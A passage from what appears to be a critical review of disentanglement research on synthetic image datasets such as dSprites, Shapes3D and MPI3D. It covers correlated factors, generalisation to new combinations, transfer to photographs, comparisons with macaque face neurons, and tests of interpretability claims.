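- MPI3D: two movements of the robotic arm

With both factors rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the probability of a combination is

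p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp(−(c₁ − c₂)² / 2σ²)

A smaller σ means a stronger correlation. At σ = 0.7, the most mismatched combination is 36% as likely as a matched one. That ratio falls to 4% at σ = 0.4 and to about four in a million at σ = 0.2. All other factors stayed independent and uniform.

The researchers trained the same six methods as Locatello and colleagues, with six settings and five seeds each. With the two stronger correlations on Shapes3D, the models typically used two latents for size and viewing angle, but each latent changed both. One latent increased size and angle together, while the other changed them in opposite directions, over only the small range that the training data covered.

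For example, if size and angle are standard Gaussians with a correlation of 0.9, a code with one latent for each has correlated latents. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are independent, with variances of 1.9 and 0.1. The pressure towards independent latents therefore favours the entangled code, which uses the scaled sum and difference as its latents.

Träuble and colleagues prove that if the factors are dependent and the prior treats the latents as independent, a model that matches the data distribution exactly must be entangled. This is because a disentangled model would generate some combinations of factor values more often than they occur in the data. The result is worse for disentanglement than the impossibility theorem, where entangled and disentangled models fit the data equally well.

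To measure the effect, they calculated how hard it is to separate two factors using their latents. Higher values in this table mean more entanglement:

| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Median of other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| dSprites, rotation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
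| MPI3D, two arm movements | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

The effect is large on Shapes3D and much smaller on the other two datasets, where the factors were already harder to separate. At σ = 0.7, the models still separated the factors fairly well. The usual disentanglement scores cover all the factors, so they were not enough to reveal the problem with a single pair.

### How few labels repair the code

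Träuble and colleagues undid much of the entanglement after training. They used a small set of labelled images to find the two latents that mattered most for the correlated factors. They fitted a linear regression to predict both factors from those latents, then replaced the latents with the predictions.

On Shapes3D with σ = 0.2, 100 labels reduced the entanglement of size and viewing angle from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 labels reduced it only to 0.15. With σ = 0.4, 100 labels reduced it from 0.26 to 0.10, close to the level of the uncorrelated pairs. The 100 labelled images are about 0.02% of the dataset, but someone must already know which factors are correlated. The linear version can also fail when a factor has no natural order, as with colour, or when the correlation is spread over more than two latents.

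Training on pairs of images worked even better. Ada-GVAE, trained on pairs that differed in one factor, often reached a perfect DCI disentanglement score on Shapes3D, no matter how strong the correlation was. The pairs followed the correlated distribution, so the model didn't need many unusual combinations of factors in its training data.

### Methods designed for correlated factors

*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) points out that even full supervision can't produce independent latents that each encode one of two correlated factors, because latents that encode them accurately must be correlated too. The paper proposes a weaker requirement, based on conditional independence, in place of independence. Methods for correlated data therefore need to penalise something other than total correlation.

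*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) requires only that every combination of latent values be possible, even if some are rare. Simon and colleagues use much the same condition in their identifiability proof for dependent factors. Roth and colleagues' method, HFS, takes two latents at a time, lists every combination of the values that occur in a batch of codes, finds the combination farthest from any actual code, and penalises that distance.

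For example, suppose two factors fill a square with sides of length 1. A code that follows the sides has no penalty, even if most images lie near the diagonal. Rotating the code by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond and raises the penalty to 0.5, which is the distance from each corner of the box around the diamond to the nearest point of the diamond.

Roth and colleagues trained models on correlated data and scored them on uncorrelated data. They used σ = 0.1 for correlated pairs and σ = 0.2 when one factor was correlated with all the others. The table shows median DCI disentanglement for the beta-VAE with and without HFS:

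| Training data | Shapes3D, beta-VAE | Shapes3D, with HFS | dSprites, beta-VAE | dSprites, with HFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| One correlated pair | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Two correlated pairs | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Three correlated pairs | 0.37 | 0.48 | not possible | not possible |
| One factor correlated with all others | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

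HFS helped in every case, including without correlation, but it didn't remove the problem. One possible reason is that, under a strong correlation, some combinations hardly ever appear in a batch. The codes then fill only a strip along the diagonal, and the penalty may favour the rotated code after all. The comparison also uses well-tuned settings for each method, which a user without labels might not find.

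*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) searches the latent space of a trained model for better directions. It used Shapes3D with a moderate correlation between two factors (0.4 on a similar scale), a level at which VAEs failed to recover them. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and correlated pair, directions that change the image in separate ways matched the factors better than the original latents.

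On Shapes3D, correlation did little harm to the method in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025). DCI disentanglement was 0.84 without correlation and 0.80 with three correlated pairs at σ = 0.1, a much smaller drop than for the beta-VAE. The method's objective checks whether mixing parts of the codes of different images produces valid images, and doesn't penalise correlation between latents. However, each condition had only three seeds, and someone has to specify the mixing rules in advance, so the method still relies on an assumption, though a different one.

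Correlation also affects the scores themselves. *DisUnknown* (2021) describes a subset of Shapes3D in which knowing the wall hue narrows the floor hue from ten values to three. Even with perfect latents, either factor can then score at most ln 3 / ln 10, or 0.48, on MIG. If the other four factors scored perfectly, the average would be 0.83. A fall in MIG on correlated data may therefore be partly due to how MIG is calculated, which is a good reason to test on uncorrelated images, as Roth and colleagues do.

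### Is an altered dataset a fair test?

These experiments are arguably contrived, so they give little evidence about how often VAEs fail on ordinary data. Zietlow and colleagues used the factor labels and a failed beta-VAE to design images that would make other VAEs fail, and ordinary photographs don't contain patterns designed this way. XYSquares is also an extreme case, since real objects don't jump between cells of a grid. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real data have the local structure that VAEs need.

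But people designed the original datasets too, choosing a complete grid of combinations, small steps between values, and factors that a programmer could set separately. Michlo and colleagues add that the list of factors is also a choice. A researcher could describe a colour by its hue, saturation and brightness or by its amounts of red, green and blue, and whether a latent counts as disentangled could depend on which description they use.

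The altered images are atypical, as the objection says, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on their being typical. If a VAE recovered factors simply because they generated the images, adding a faint pattern that preserved them all would not affect the results so much. The correlation experiments are also much less contrived, because correlated properties are common in real data.

A more useful response is to state the favourable structure as an assumption. Horan, Richardson and Weiss prove in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?* that the factors can be recovered if they are non-Gaussian and the images preserve small distances between factor values. Hue and scale break the second condition, so Gupta and colleagues instead give their model a map whose shape matches those factors. Such assumptions can at least be checked when the factors are known.

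A high score on the original images is good evidence that a method can separate independent factors when they line up with the local variance. It can also show that one VAE exploits this alignment better than another, but it is poor evidence for ranking a VAE against a different kind of method. On the original Shapes3D, the beta-VAE scored 0.60 on MIG and PCL scored 0.44, but on the altered images the beta-VAE scored 0.09 and PCL scored 0.47.

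## Do the results carry over to new combinations and real images?

Most of the scores so far come from models trained on every combination of factor values. Researchers have also tested models on combinations missing from training, on photographs, and on data for which nobody has a complete list of factors.

### Combinations missing from training

If one latent encodes shape and another encodes horizontal position, a model that has seen squares on the left and hearts on the right ought to be able to draw a square on the right. Researchers call this combinatorial generalisation. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested it by removing parts of dSprites and Shapes3D before training:

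| Test | Missing from dSprites | Missing from Shapes3D |
|---|---|---|
| Recombination to element | Ellipses within a narrow range of sizes, rotations and positions (about 3,000 images) | Cylinders at one size and viewing angle, with all three hues above 0.5 (64 images) |
| Recombination to range | All squares in the right half (122,880 images) | All pills in half of the object hues (60,000 images) |
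| Extrapolation | All shapes in the right half (368,640 images) | Half of the floor hues (240,000 images) |

Only the first two rows test new combinations. The factor values in the last row never appear in the training data, so even a perfectly disentangled code might not help.

The researchers trained ordinary VAEs, beta-VAEs with a beta of 8 or 12, and FactorVAEs at three strengths. They used three seeds for each and reported the most disentangled run. On both datasets, every model could reconstruct the images in the first row, but none could reliably reconstruct those in the other two.

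More disentangled models did no better. Given a square on the right, entangled models tended to produce a blob in the correct place, while disentangled models produced a recognisable shape of the wrong kind, usually the most similar one that had appeared there in training. On the easiest test, entangled models were often slightly better, because a beta of 12 made the disentangled models turn small ellipses into circles.

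Montero and colleagues also trained a decoder on the true factor values, which are a perfectly disentangled code. Its error on the missing images was lower, but it still didn't draw the missing combinations. Training constrains the decoder's output only for the codes it receives, which never include the code for a square on the right. Its output for that code depends on how the network extrapolates.

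Plain reconstruction may do too little to make a model treat the factors separately. The researchers therefore designed a composition task, in which the model receives two dSprites images and the name of a factor. If the factor is shape, the model must redraw the first image with the second image's shape. Models learned quite disentangled codes on this task even with a beta of 1, but the pattern of failures stayed the same. The reconstruction loss on the easiest test was 14, compared with 37 on that model's training images. When a whole range of combinations was missing, the loss rose from 50 in training to 346, and for extrapolation it rose from 32 to more than 19,000.

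### Factors that share pixels

The encoder also fails on new combinations. In the follow-up paper *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) examined where the encoder placed combinations left out of training. They used the composition task to get highly disentangled models, and again left out squares on the right side of the image in dSprites and pills in half of the hues in Shapes3D. The codes for these images shifted towards the codes of training images, so the encoding was already wrong before decoding.

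Encoders trained directly to predict the true factor values made similar errors, even though each output was designed to represent exactly one factor. An encoder can therefore be disentangled on every training image and still confuse the factors on a new combination.

The failures all involved shape combined with position or colour. Montero and colleagues suggest that these combinations are hard because both factors affect the same pixels. In dSprites, whether a pixel is white depends on both what the shape is and where it is. By contrast, floor hue and wall hue in Shapes3D colour separate parts of the image, so a model can learn one rule for the floor pixels and another for the wall pixels, and the two rules will work for any pair of hues.

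To test this, they removed images with a floor hue below 0.25 and a wall hue above 0.75. The models reconstructed the missing combinations, and the encoder placed them correctly. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because this removed only 6% of the images (6 of the 100 hue pairs), while removing the pills took out 12.5%. But the models also succeeded on MPI3D, the robotic-arm dataset, when the training images included no cylinders or spheres on a salmon background. That removed at least a ninth of the images, about as much as in the MPI3D test the models failed, which left out cylinders in half of the arm's vertical range. The amount of missing data is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference.

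Another possible explanation is that shape is a category while the latents are continuous. The researchers tried CascadeVAE, which has both discrete and continuous latents, but it still failed to draw a familiar shape in a new position. They also tried the spatial broadcast decoder, which gives the network explicit pixel coordinates. It had worked in earlier experiments on images of a single circle, with the central positions left out of training. The researchers reproduced that result, but the model failed when the images showed either a triangle or a square and only squares in the centre were left out.

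### Does disentanglement help at all?

Other studies found a link between disentanglement and generalisation. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) compared 17 approaches, ranging from unsupervised VAEs to networks trained on factor labels. The study trained models on about 30% of the images and tested how well they predicted factor values in images with new combinations, values between those in training, or values outside the training range. None generalised consistently well. Models did moderately well on some artificial images, including Shapes3D, and much worse on more realistic data. However, disentanglement correlated with performance (0.63).

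Mahon and colleagues found correlations in the same direction, even though their models were generally poor at recognising new combinations. Their test doesn't involve the decoder, so an encoder can score well even when the model can't generate the new image.

These results can be reconciled. In the 2021 tests by Montero and colleagues, nearly every model passed the easy condition and failed the hard ones, which left little variation for disentanglement to explain. A correlation can appear on tasks where models partly succeed. The figure from Schott and colleagues also covers models trained in very different ways, so label supervision could improve both disentanglement and performance. Disentanglement probably helps somewhat in intermediate cases, but it clearly isn't enough for the hard ones.

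Object-centric models, which divide an image into objects and give each one its own part of the code, may do better. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) reports that they can generalise to new combinations of an object's properties in the same hard tests on dSprites and Shapes3D. Removing squares from half of the positions leaves only half as many squares as hearts in the training data, and the paper corrects this imbalance by showing the remaining squares more often during training. However, most of the experiments used only one seed. Visualising the code also gave no useful information about how the models succeeded, so it is unclear whether they separate shape from position or solve the task in some other way.

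### From renderings to photographs

Researchers can record the factors behind photographs by building the scene themselves. Gondal, Wüthrich and colleagues (2019), in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, put a robotic arm in a closed box and had it hold 3D-printed objects in front of cameras. The resulting dataset, MPI3D, has seven factors:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
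| Object colour | 6 |
| Object shape | 6 |
| Object size | 2 |
| Camera height | 3 |
| Background colour | 3 |
| Rotation of the arm's first joint | 40 |
| Rotation of the arm's second joint | 40 |

The dataset has three versions, each containing all 1,036,800 combinations of the factors. One version consists of photographs, one of renderings that are almost indistinguishable from the photographs, and one of deliberately simplified renderings. Researchers can therefore change the realism of the images while keeping the factors fixed. The design also avoids the problem with rotation in dSprites. Many of the objects are symmetrical, but their axes of symmetry never line up with the arm's joints, so the arm's position is always visible.

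Gondal and colleagues trained the six methods from the 2019 study on each version, with five settings and three seeds, for 270 models in all. The networks received 64 × 64 images. Reconstructions were worst on the photographs and next worst on the realistic renderings.

Models trained on renderings had much lower MIG scores on photographs than models trained on photographs. When reconstructing photographs, a FactorVAE trained on the simplified renderings failed completely. One trained on the realistic renderings almost always got the background, camera height and arm position right, but often got the object wrong, probably because the object covers few pixels. Even models trained and tested on the same version of the dataset had trouble with some shapes, such as the pyramid and cone, and with similar colours, such as olive and brown.

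Settings transferred better than trained models. The researchers picked the method and settings that scored best on renderings, used them to train a model on photographs, and compared the result with a randomly chosen model. The model with the picked settings did better 72% of the time when the settings came from the realistic renderings and 78% when they came from the simplified ones, against 50% for chance. With only three seeds per setting, the 6-point difference may well be noise. Both figures are much higher than the 59% that Locatello and colleagues got when moving settings between different datasets, probably because all versions of MPI3D show the same scene.

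Good results on a simulation of a scene are therefore useful evidence about which method to use on photographs of that scene, but weaker evidence about photographs of anything else. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* compared six types of VAE on dSprites, Shapes3D, MPI3D, CelebA and SmallNORB, and no type was best on all five. The beta-VAE did worse on complex datasets when the number of factors approached the number of latents.

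The photographs in MPI3D are also very controlled, with uniform lighting, one object at a time and independent factors. Schott and colleagues found that models generalised poorly on MPI3D, but an additional check indicated that using photographs wasn't by itself the cause. Ordinary photographs differ from dSprites in other ways besides having real pixels.

### A robot finger and a cube

Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, made a harder dataset in which a robot finger with three joints moves near a cube. The seven factors are the three joint angles, the cube's two position coordinates, its rotation and its colour. The finger can hide part of the cube. Some combinations are impossible because the finger can't pass through the cube or the floor. The dataset has one million simulated images at 128 × 128 pixels, covering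 about 0.07% of the possible combinations, and 1,809 labelled photographs of the real robot.

The networks that Locatello and colleagues had used never captured all the factors on this dataset. Cube rotation and the lowest joint were the hardest, again because they change few pixels. Dittadi and colleagues built a much deeper network, with 23 convolutional layers in the encoder, and trained 1,080 beta-VAEs. Most of these produced detailed reconstructions.

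But better reconstructions didn't lead to disentanglement. Half of the models trained without any information about the factors and learned entangled codes. The other half trained on pairs of images that differed in exactly one factor, with no label for which one. Of these, 29% scored above 0.99 on DCI disentanglement. The best ones could draw impossible scenes in which the finger passed through the cube, so they had separated factors that were not independent in the data.

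Dittadi and colleagues then tested whether disentanglement helps when conditions change. They trained small models to predict the factors from the code, and tested them on images that differed from their training images:

| Test images | Had the encoder trained on similar images? | Link between disentanglement and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cube colours new to the predictor | Yes | Strong for boosted trees, mild for neural networks |
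| Cube colours new to the encoder as well | No | Weaker, but still present for boosted trees |
| Photographs of the real robot | No | Minor at best |

Suppose a predictor learns to locate red cubes and then has to locate blue ones. In a disentangled code, changing the colour leaves the position latents alone, so the predictor still works. In an entangled code, it also changes the values that the predictor uses for position. The advantage of disentanglement depends on the encoder representing the blue cube correctly. If the encoder's training data contained no blue, a blue cube may change the position latents too, even if the encoder separated colour and position well during training.

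For photographs, adding noise to the input images during training helped considerably more than disentanglement did. With noise, the predictors located the cube in photographs with an average error below 5% of its range along each axis. The noise had no effect when the encoder stayed within its training distribution.

The first row of the table is good evidence for a practical benefit, and it supports the old argument that disentangled codes make later learning more robust. But the benefit requires pairs of images with a known relationship, which a collection of ordinary photographs doesn't provide. The test on photographs used encoders trained only in simulation, so it leaves open whether an encoder trained on many real robot images would show a stronger benefit.

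### How objects change in natural video

Video might provide such pairs, because consecutive frames usually show the same scene with small changes. Klindt and colleagues assumed in their identifiability proof that these changes are sparse, and they tested this assumption on real footage. They measured how each object's position and area changed between frames in two collections of videos in which people had outlined the objects.

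They described the changes with a family of distributions:

p(Δ) ∝ exp(−|Δ / λ|^α)

Here Δ is the change in one property, λ sets the typical size of a change, and α sets the shape of the distribution. The distribution is Gaussian when α is 2 and Laplace, as their model SlowVAE assumes, when α is 1. Lower values of α give more changes near zero and more very large ones. A change of at least five standard deviations happens about once in 1.7 million frames under a Gaussian, but about once in 1,200 under a Laplace distribution.

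The measured changes were clearly sparse. This is valuable because most assumptions behind identifiability proofs have never been checked on natural data. Klindt and colleagues also built two test sets from the footage. In one, computer-drawn shapes move according to the measured changes, and the other consists of outlines of real pedestrians.

The evidence supports only some of the proof's assumptions. Position and area are easier to measure from an outline than lighting, texture and pose. The proof also assumes that the factors change independently, but a pedestrian walking towards a camera gets larger and moves within the frame at the same time. Sparse changes also don't guarantee that the trained model will find the factors. SlowVAE scored poorly on the altered version of Shapes3D, even though the changes between images were as sparse as before.

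### Benchmarks for sequences

Work on sequences has since moved beyond simple outlines. Many earlier methods separated only what stays constant in a video, such as a person's identity, from what changes, such as their expression. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (Barami, Berman and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that divides both parts further, for example into age, sex, head movement and smile intensity.

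The benchmark covers six datasets and six methods, including a version of the beta-VAE for sequences. Three of the datasets are animated versions of dSprites and Shapes3D. The others contain moving cartoon characters, synthesised melodies and real air-quality measurements. The researchers' own method, which represents motion with a linear operator applied to the code, gave the best results.

The main test swaps part of the code between two sequences, decodes the result, and uses a classifier to check that only the intended factor changed. Unlike latent traversals, this produces a numerical score. Several latents can represent one factor in the benchmark, so latents must be matched to factors. One procedure trains a classifier for each factor and identifies which latents it uses. Another swaps groups of latents and checks what changes in the output. With an existing method, matching latents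 automatically rather than by hand raised the score for swaps from 0.69 to 0.70 and the score for newly sampled factors from 0.67 to 0.71.

Barami and colleagues also used vision-language models, which can answer questions about images, to list the factors in unlabelled videos and judge whether a swap had worked. This could allow testing without labels, but only for factors the model can recognise and name, which may differ from those that produced the video. They checked the judgements on both synthetic and real videos. The method seems promising for finding obvious failures, though it can't yet replace recorded factors for establishing that a latent represents only one property.

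Five of the six datasets are synthetic, and the only real one contains no images. So even in 2025, the standard quantitative comparisons for sequences relied mostly on the kind of data that dSprites had made popular eight years earlier. The paper also reports that existing methods failed on high-quality video.

### Beta-VAE latents and neurons in the macaque brain

On natural images, one can test whether a beta-VAE finds the same factors as a brain, rather than whether it finds the true ones. In *Unsupervised Deep Learning Identifies Semantic Disentanglement in Single Inferotemporal Face Patch Neurons*, Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) compared the latents of beta-VAEs trained on faces with recordings from 159 neurons in two macaques. The neurons were in a region that responds strongly to faces, and the monkeys viewed 2,100 face photographs.

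It isn't enough to show that the latents can predict a neuron's activity. Take the rotated face code from earlier, and suppose a neuron responds only to face angle. With the original code, one latent predicts its activity. With the rotated code, a linear model can predict it equally well as

0.75 × latent 1 + 0.25 × latent 2 − 0.61 × latent 3

Prediction accuracy is the same in both cases, but the rotated code needs all three latents. Higgins and colleagues therefore fitted sparse linear models, which use as few latents as possible, and scored how closely each neuron matched a single latent. The score adapts DCI completeness, with neurons in place of the known factors.

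The beta-VAE matched single neurons better than the alternatives, including deep networks trained to classify images and the active appearance model, a hand-designed description of face shape and texture that had previously explained these neurons well. Beta-VAEs that scored higher under the label-free rule by Duan and colleagues, which measures agreement with other trained copies, also matched the neurons better. The researchers also set the latents from the activity of a few neurons and used the decoder to draw recognisable versions of faces the model had not seen.

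Higgins and colleagues provide probably the most interesting evidence that the beta-VAE's axes are meaningful outside synthetic datasets. They conclude that disentangling is a plausible learning objective for the visual brain.

The match alone is not enough to support that conclusion. Two systems can have similar axes for other reasons, for example because both are sensitive to the directions in which faces vary most. The recordings come from adult animals, so they don't show how the neurons learned. They also cover a small number of neurons in one region that specialises in faces, and the same match might not hold for other objects.

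The result also depends on how the models are compared. *Explaining Face Representation in the Primate Brain Using Different Computational Models* (Chang, Egger and colleagues, 2021) compared models by how well they predicted responses in the same region. The active appearance model did best overall, though a network trained to classify objects tied with it on some sets of images. A model can therefore predict neurons' responses very well without matching the neurons one to one, and the beta-VAE's advantage is specifically in one-to-one matching.

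The labels on the latents, such as "age" and "gender", are as uncertain as any other labels based on traversals. A neuron and a latent could both respond to the same mixture of properties and still match closely. To test for this, researchers could generate faces that differ in only one property and measure whether the neuron and its matching latent respond in the same way.

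## Which interpretability claims have been tested on these datasets?

Labeling a latent "size" suggests that people can use it to control an object's size, that changing it affects nothing else, and that it carries no information about other properties. Researchers have tested versions of all three claims on dSprites and Shapes3D, as well as the claim that sparser representations are easier to interpret.

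### "People can understand the units"

Disentanglement scores involve no human judgement. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested whether codes with higher scores are easier for people to use. Participants see two images from the same decoder and try to make the first match the second by moving sliders, one for each latent of the first image. This should be quick for anyone who knows what each slider does.

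Fifteen people, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, took part in the dSprites experiment. Each person worked with three decoders, all with five latents: one from an ordinary autoencoder, one from a VAE, and one that takes the true factor values. Each decoder came with five target images to match. A match required 90% agreement between the images, and people could skip a target after trying for 30 seconds.

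| Decoder | DCI disentanglement | MIG | Targets matched | Difficulty rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 |
| VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 |
| True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |

The scores predicted which decoders people would find easier. The order was the same on a second dataset, made up of curves that are each the sum of a straight line and a sine wave. But three decoders are too few to show how closely success follows a score, and none of them was a beta-VAE. The order also depends on how success is measured. When Ross and colleagues added up the error over the full time people spent on each target, the dSprites VAE did slightly worse than the autoencoder.

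The VAEs for dSprites and the curves had the same DCI disentanglement, 0.40, but people rated the dSprites one much harder (6.2 vs. 4.1). The true factors were about equally hard on both datasets, so the datasets probably don't explain the gap. In the dSprites VAE, two latents moved the object diagonally, which confused a participant who was thinking aloud. In the VAE for curves, one latent set the slope and another set the height, so people could adjust those directly.

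Ross and colleagues compared this task with a more familiar one, in which people look at latent traversals or example images and guess whether a latent's value is low, medium or high. The more familiar task did not reliably separate the decoders. On the curves, people who saw example images were right 81% of the time with the autoencoder and 65% of the time with the true factors. Participants said they matched pictures without working out what the latent meant. Rotation was especially hard because its lowest and highest values look the same. People can therefore answer questions about traversals correctly without understanding the model.

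The researchers also tried the slider task on MNIST digits, which have no known list of true factors. People matched 38% of targets with an autoencoder, 40% with a VAE, 62% with a beta-TCVAE and 73% with a beta-TCVAE trained with digit labels. This is some evidence, though not strong, that methods with better scores on synthetic images also help people on real ones. Each model had only 15 participants, and even the difference between 38% and 73% was not statistically significant at the strict threshold the study set to allow for its 435 tests.

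The real gaps may be larger because the MNIST analysis excluded anyone who matched none of the seven targets. This removed 58% of the people who tried a ten-latent autoencoder but only 12% of those who tried the ten-latent label-trained model.

### "Changing this unit changes only that property"

*A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, the 2025 comparison of six types of VAE on five datasets, tries to replace visual judgements of traversals with measurements. The framework moves one latent between −3 and 3, decodes the result and calculates two numbers. Causal effect strength is the average squared change in the image. Specificity measures how concentrated the change is:

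specificity = 1 / (H + ε)

Here H is the entropy of the distribution of squared changes across the pixels, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Specificity depends on where the image changes, not on which properties change. A latent that controls only the wall hue in Shapes3D gets a low value because it recolours a large area, while one that mixes an object's shape with its size gets a higher value because it affects fewer pixels. If a change is spread evenly over n pixels, specificity is about 1 / ln n, or 0.19 for 200 pixels and 0.13 for 2,000. The ordinary VAE averaged 0.19 on dSprites and 0.12 on Shapes3D, so the area that changes could account for most of the difference between the datasets.

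The measure is also unreliable when a latent has almost no effect on the image. The comparison included a VQ-VAE, whose latents can take only values from a fixed list. Its specificity on dSprites was above 200,000, because most changes to a latent left the image unchanged.

Another part of the framework comes closer to testing the claim by changing one factor in the input image and recording how the latents respond. Its score, circuit modularity, is one minus the average absolute correlation between the responses to different factors. A code with ten latents would score about 0.89 if each factor changed only its own latent. A score near zero means that the latents respond in almost the same way to every factor. On dSprites, the beta-VAE scored 0.001, although it had the highest DCI disentanglement (0.305), while the ordinary VAE scored 0.132 with a DCI score of 0.100. The beta-VAE's circuit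 modularity is hard to reconcile with its other results, so the measure may not work as intended.

The framework also traces each factor's effect through the layers of the encoder. In the dSprites beta-VAE, it attributes shares of 0.139, 0.120 and 0.001 of shape's effect to the three convolutional layers, and nearly the same shares for the other factors. The paper concludes that the last of these layers adds little, but the low figure can't mean that the layer is unimportant, because everything the encoder passes to the latents goes through it.

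The paper's main finding is that models with higher DCI disentanglement had lower causal effect strength, with correlations of −0.95 on dSprites and −0.98 on Shapes3D. The paper's conclusion extends this trade-off to all five datasets, but the correlations on CelebA and SmallNORB were positive and not significant. The trade-off could not be tested on MPI3D because the DCI calculation produced infinite values.

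Even the two strong correlations are based on very few points. The dSprites correlation uses five model averages, and without the beta-VAE it is only −0.42. The Shapes3D correlation matches a calculation that leaves out DIP-VAE-II. Including that model's reported averages gives −0.92.

The trade-off is also unsurprising, because a higher beta makes some latents noisier and others collapse, so the decoder responds to them less. When the researchers raised beta from 1 to 16 on dSprites, using one seed, the average effect fell from 8.1 to 3.1. DCI disentanglement rose from 0.09 to 0.57, though not steadily.

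A more direct test would be to change one latent and use a classifier to check which factors change, much as Barami and colleagues do for sequences.

### "Sparser is more interpretable"

A sparse autoencoder represents a network's activations using a few active units from a large set. Researchers hope this sparsity will make each unit stand for a single recognisable feature. In *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, Roy, Misra and Singh (2026) used dSprites and Shapes3D to examine what happens when a sparse autoencoder becomes very sparse.

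They trained an ordinary VAE on each dataset together with a sparse autoencoder, which had 8,192 units and was attached to the encoder's convolutional features. During training, they gradually reduced the number of units that could be active for one image from 500 to 50. In a separate experiment, they replaced this limit with a growing penalty on the units' total activation. Each experiment used three seeds.

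The study calls a unit dead if it is active on fewer than 0.1% of images, and specialised if its mutual information with any one factor is above 0.5. The last column below divides the number of specialised units by the number that aren't dead:

| Dataset and method | Dead units | Specialised units | Specialised share of live units |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, limit of 500 | 1.2% | 1,188 | 15% |
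| dSprites, limit of 50 | 34.4% | 1,188 or 328 | 22% or 6% |
| dSprites, activation penalty | 41.7% | 479 | 10% |
| Shapes3D, limit of 500 | 4.8% | 905 | 12% |
| Shapes3D, limit of 50 | 62.7% | 328 | 11% |
| Shapes3D, activation penalty | 90.6% | 86 | 11% |

Roy and colleagues conclude that interpretability collapses under extreme sparsity. Training for another 100 epochs (passes through the data) revived no dead units on dSprites and only about 3% on Shapes3D. Dead units clearly increase, but the evidence that interpretability collapses is much weaker.

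The paper gives two counts of specialised units for dSprites with a limit of 50. Its later experiment starts from about 1,188 units, which suggests that the higher count is correct. If so, the number of specialised units may not have fallen on dSprites.

On Shapes3D, sparsity left fewer live units and fewer specialised ones, but the share of live units that were specialised by the study's own measure stayed at 11% to 12%. A dataset with six factors may have little use for 8,192 units, so losing many of them doesn't necessarily reduce interpretability.

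Another problem is that the definition of "specialised" requires a strong link with one factor but doesn't rule out links with others. The earlier example of a latent that combines shape and scale would count as specialised, since it has 1.10 nats of mutual information with shape and 1.79 with scale.

The threshold also excludes some perfectly selective units. A unit that switches on for exactly one of the ten wall hues in Shapes3D has only 0.33 nats (0.47 bits) of mutual information with wall hue, which is below the 0.5 threshold in either measure. With 50 of 8,192 units active per image, the average unit is active on 0.6% of images, so its mutual information with any factor is far below the threshold. Lowering the limit on active units therefore reduces how many units can qualify, however selective they are. Roy and colleagues repeated the count with thresholds from 0.2 to 0.8, but this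 addresses neither problem.

They also call it a paradox that MIG stayed stable while so many units died, but MIG describes the VAE's ten latents, and the dead units are in the sparse autoencoder. MIG was probably not stable everywhere either, since with the activation penalty on dSprites it was 0.226 with a standard deviation of 0.248.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, compared two meanings of sparsity. With latent sparsity, only a few latents are far from zero for any one image. With dependency sparsity, each latent affects only a few pixels, so most entries of the decoder's Jacobian are zero. They added a penalty for each to FactorVAE, to the diffusion method EncDiff, and to DisCo, which is based on a generative adversarial network (an image generator trained to fool a second network). These are the DCI disentanglement scores on Shapes3D over three seeds:

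| Method | Original | With latent sparsity | With dependency sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.48 ± 0.12 | 0.48 ± 0.15 | 0.58 ± 0.03 |
| EncDiff | 0.90 ± 0.05 | 0.89 ± 0.06 | 0.95 ± 0.01 |
| DisCo | 0.71 ± 0.02 | 0.71 ± 0.02 | 0.71 ± 0.02 |

The researchers repeated the comparison on Cars3D and MPI3D and also calculated the FactorVAE score. Dependency sparsity beat latent sparsity in 17 of the 18 comparisons. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds, so this consistency is more convincing than any single result.

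Zheng and colleagues also prove that dependency sparsity can separate latents that affect different parts of the data. The proof assumes a smooth, invertible and sufficiently nonlinear decoder, and factors that can take any combination of values. Floor hue and wall hue in Shapes3D are good candidates for this separation because they colour separate areas. The theorem is much less useful for dSprites, where every factor can affect nearly all the same pixels. The main comparison doesn't include dSprites.

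Latent sparsity is an odd requirement for these images. Every object has a size, a shape and an orientation, so no factor is ever absent. Sparse codes make more sense when most features are missing from most examples, which is probably true of concepts in text. The results are a reason not to add this penalty to models of Shapes3D, but they are weaker evidence about sparse autoencoders in language models.

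### "A concept unit holds only its concept"

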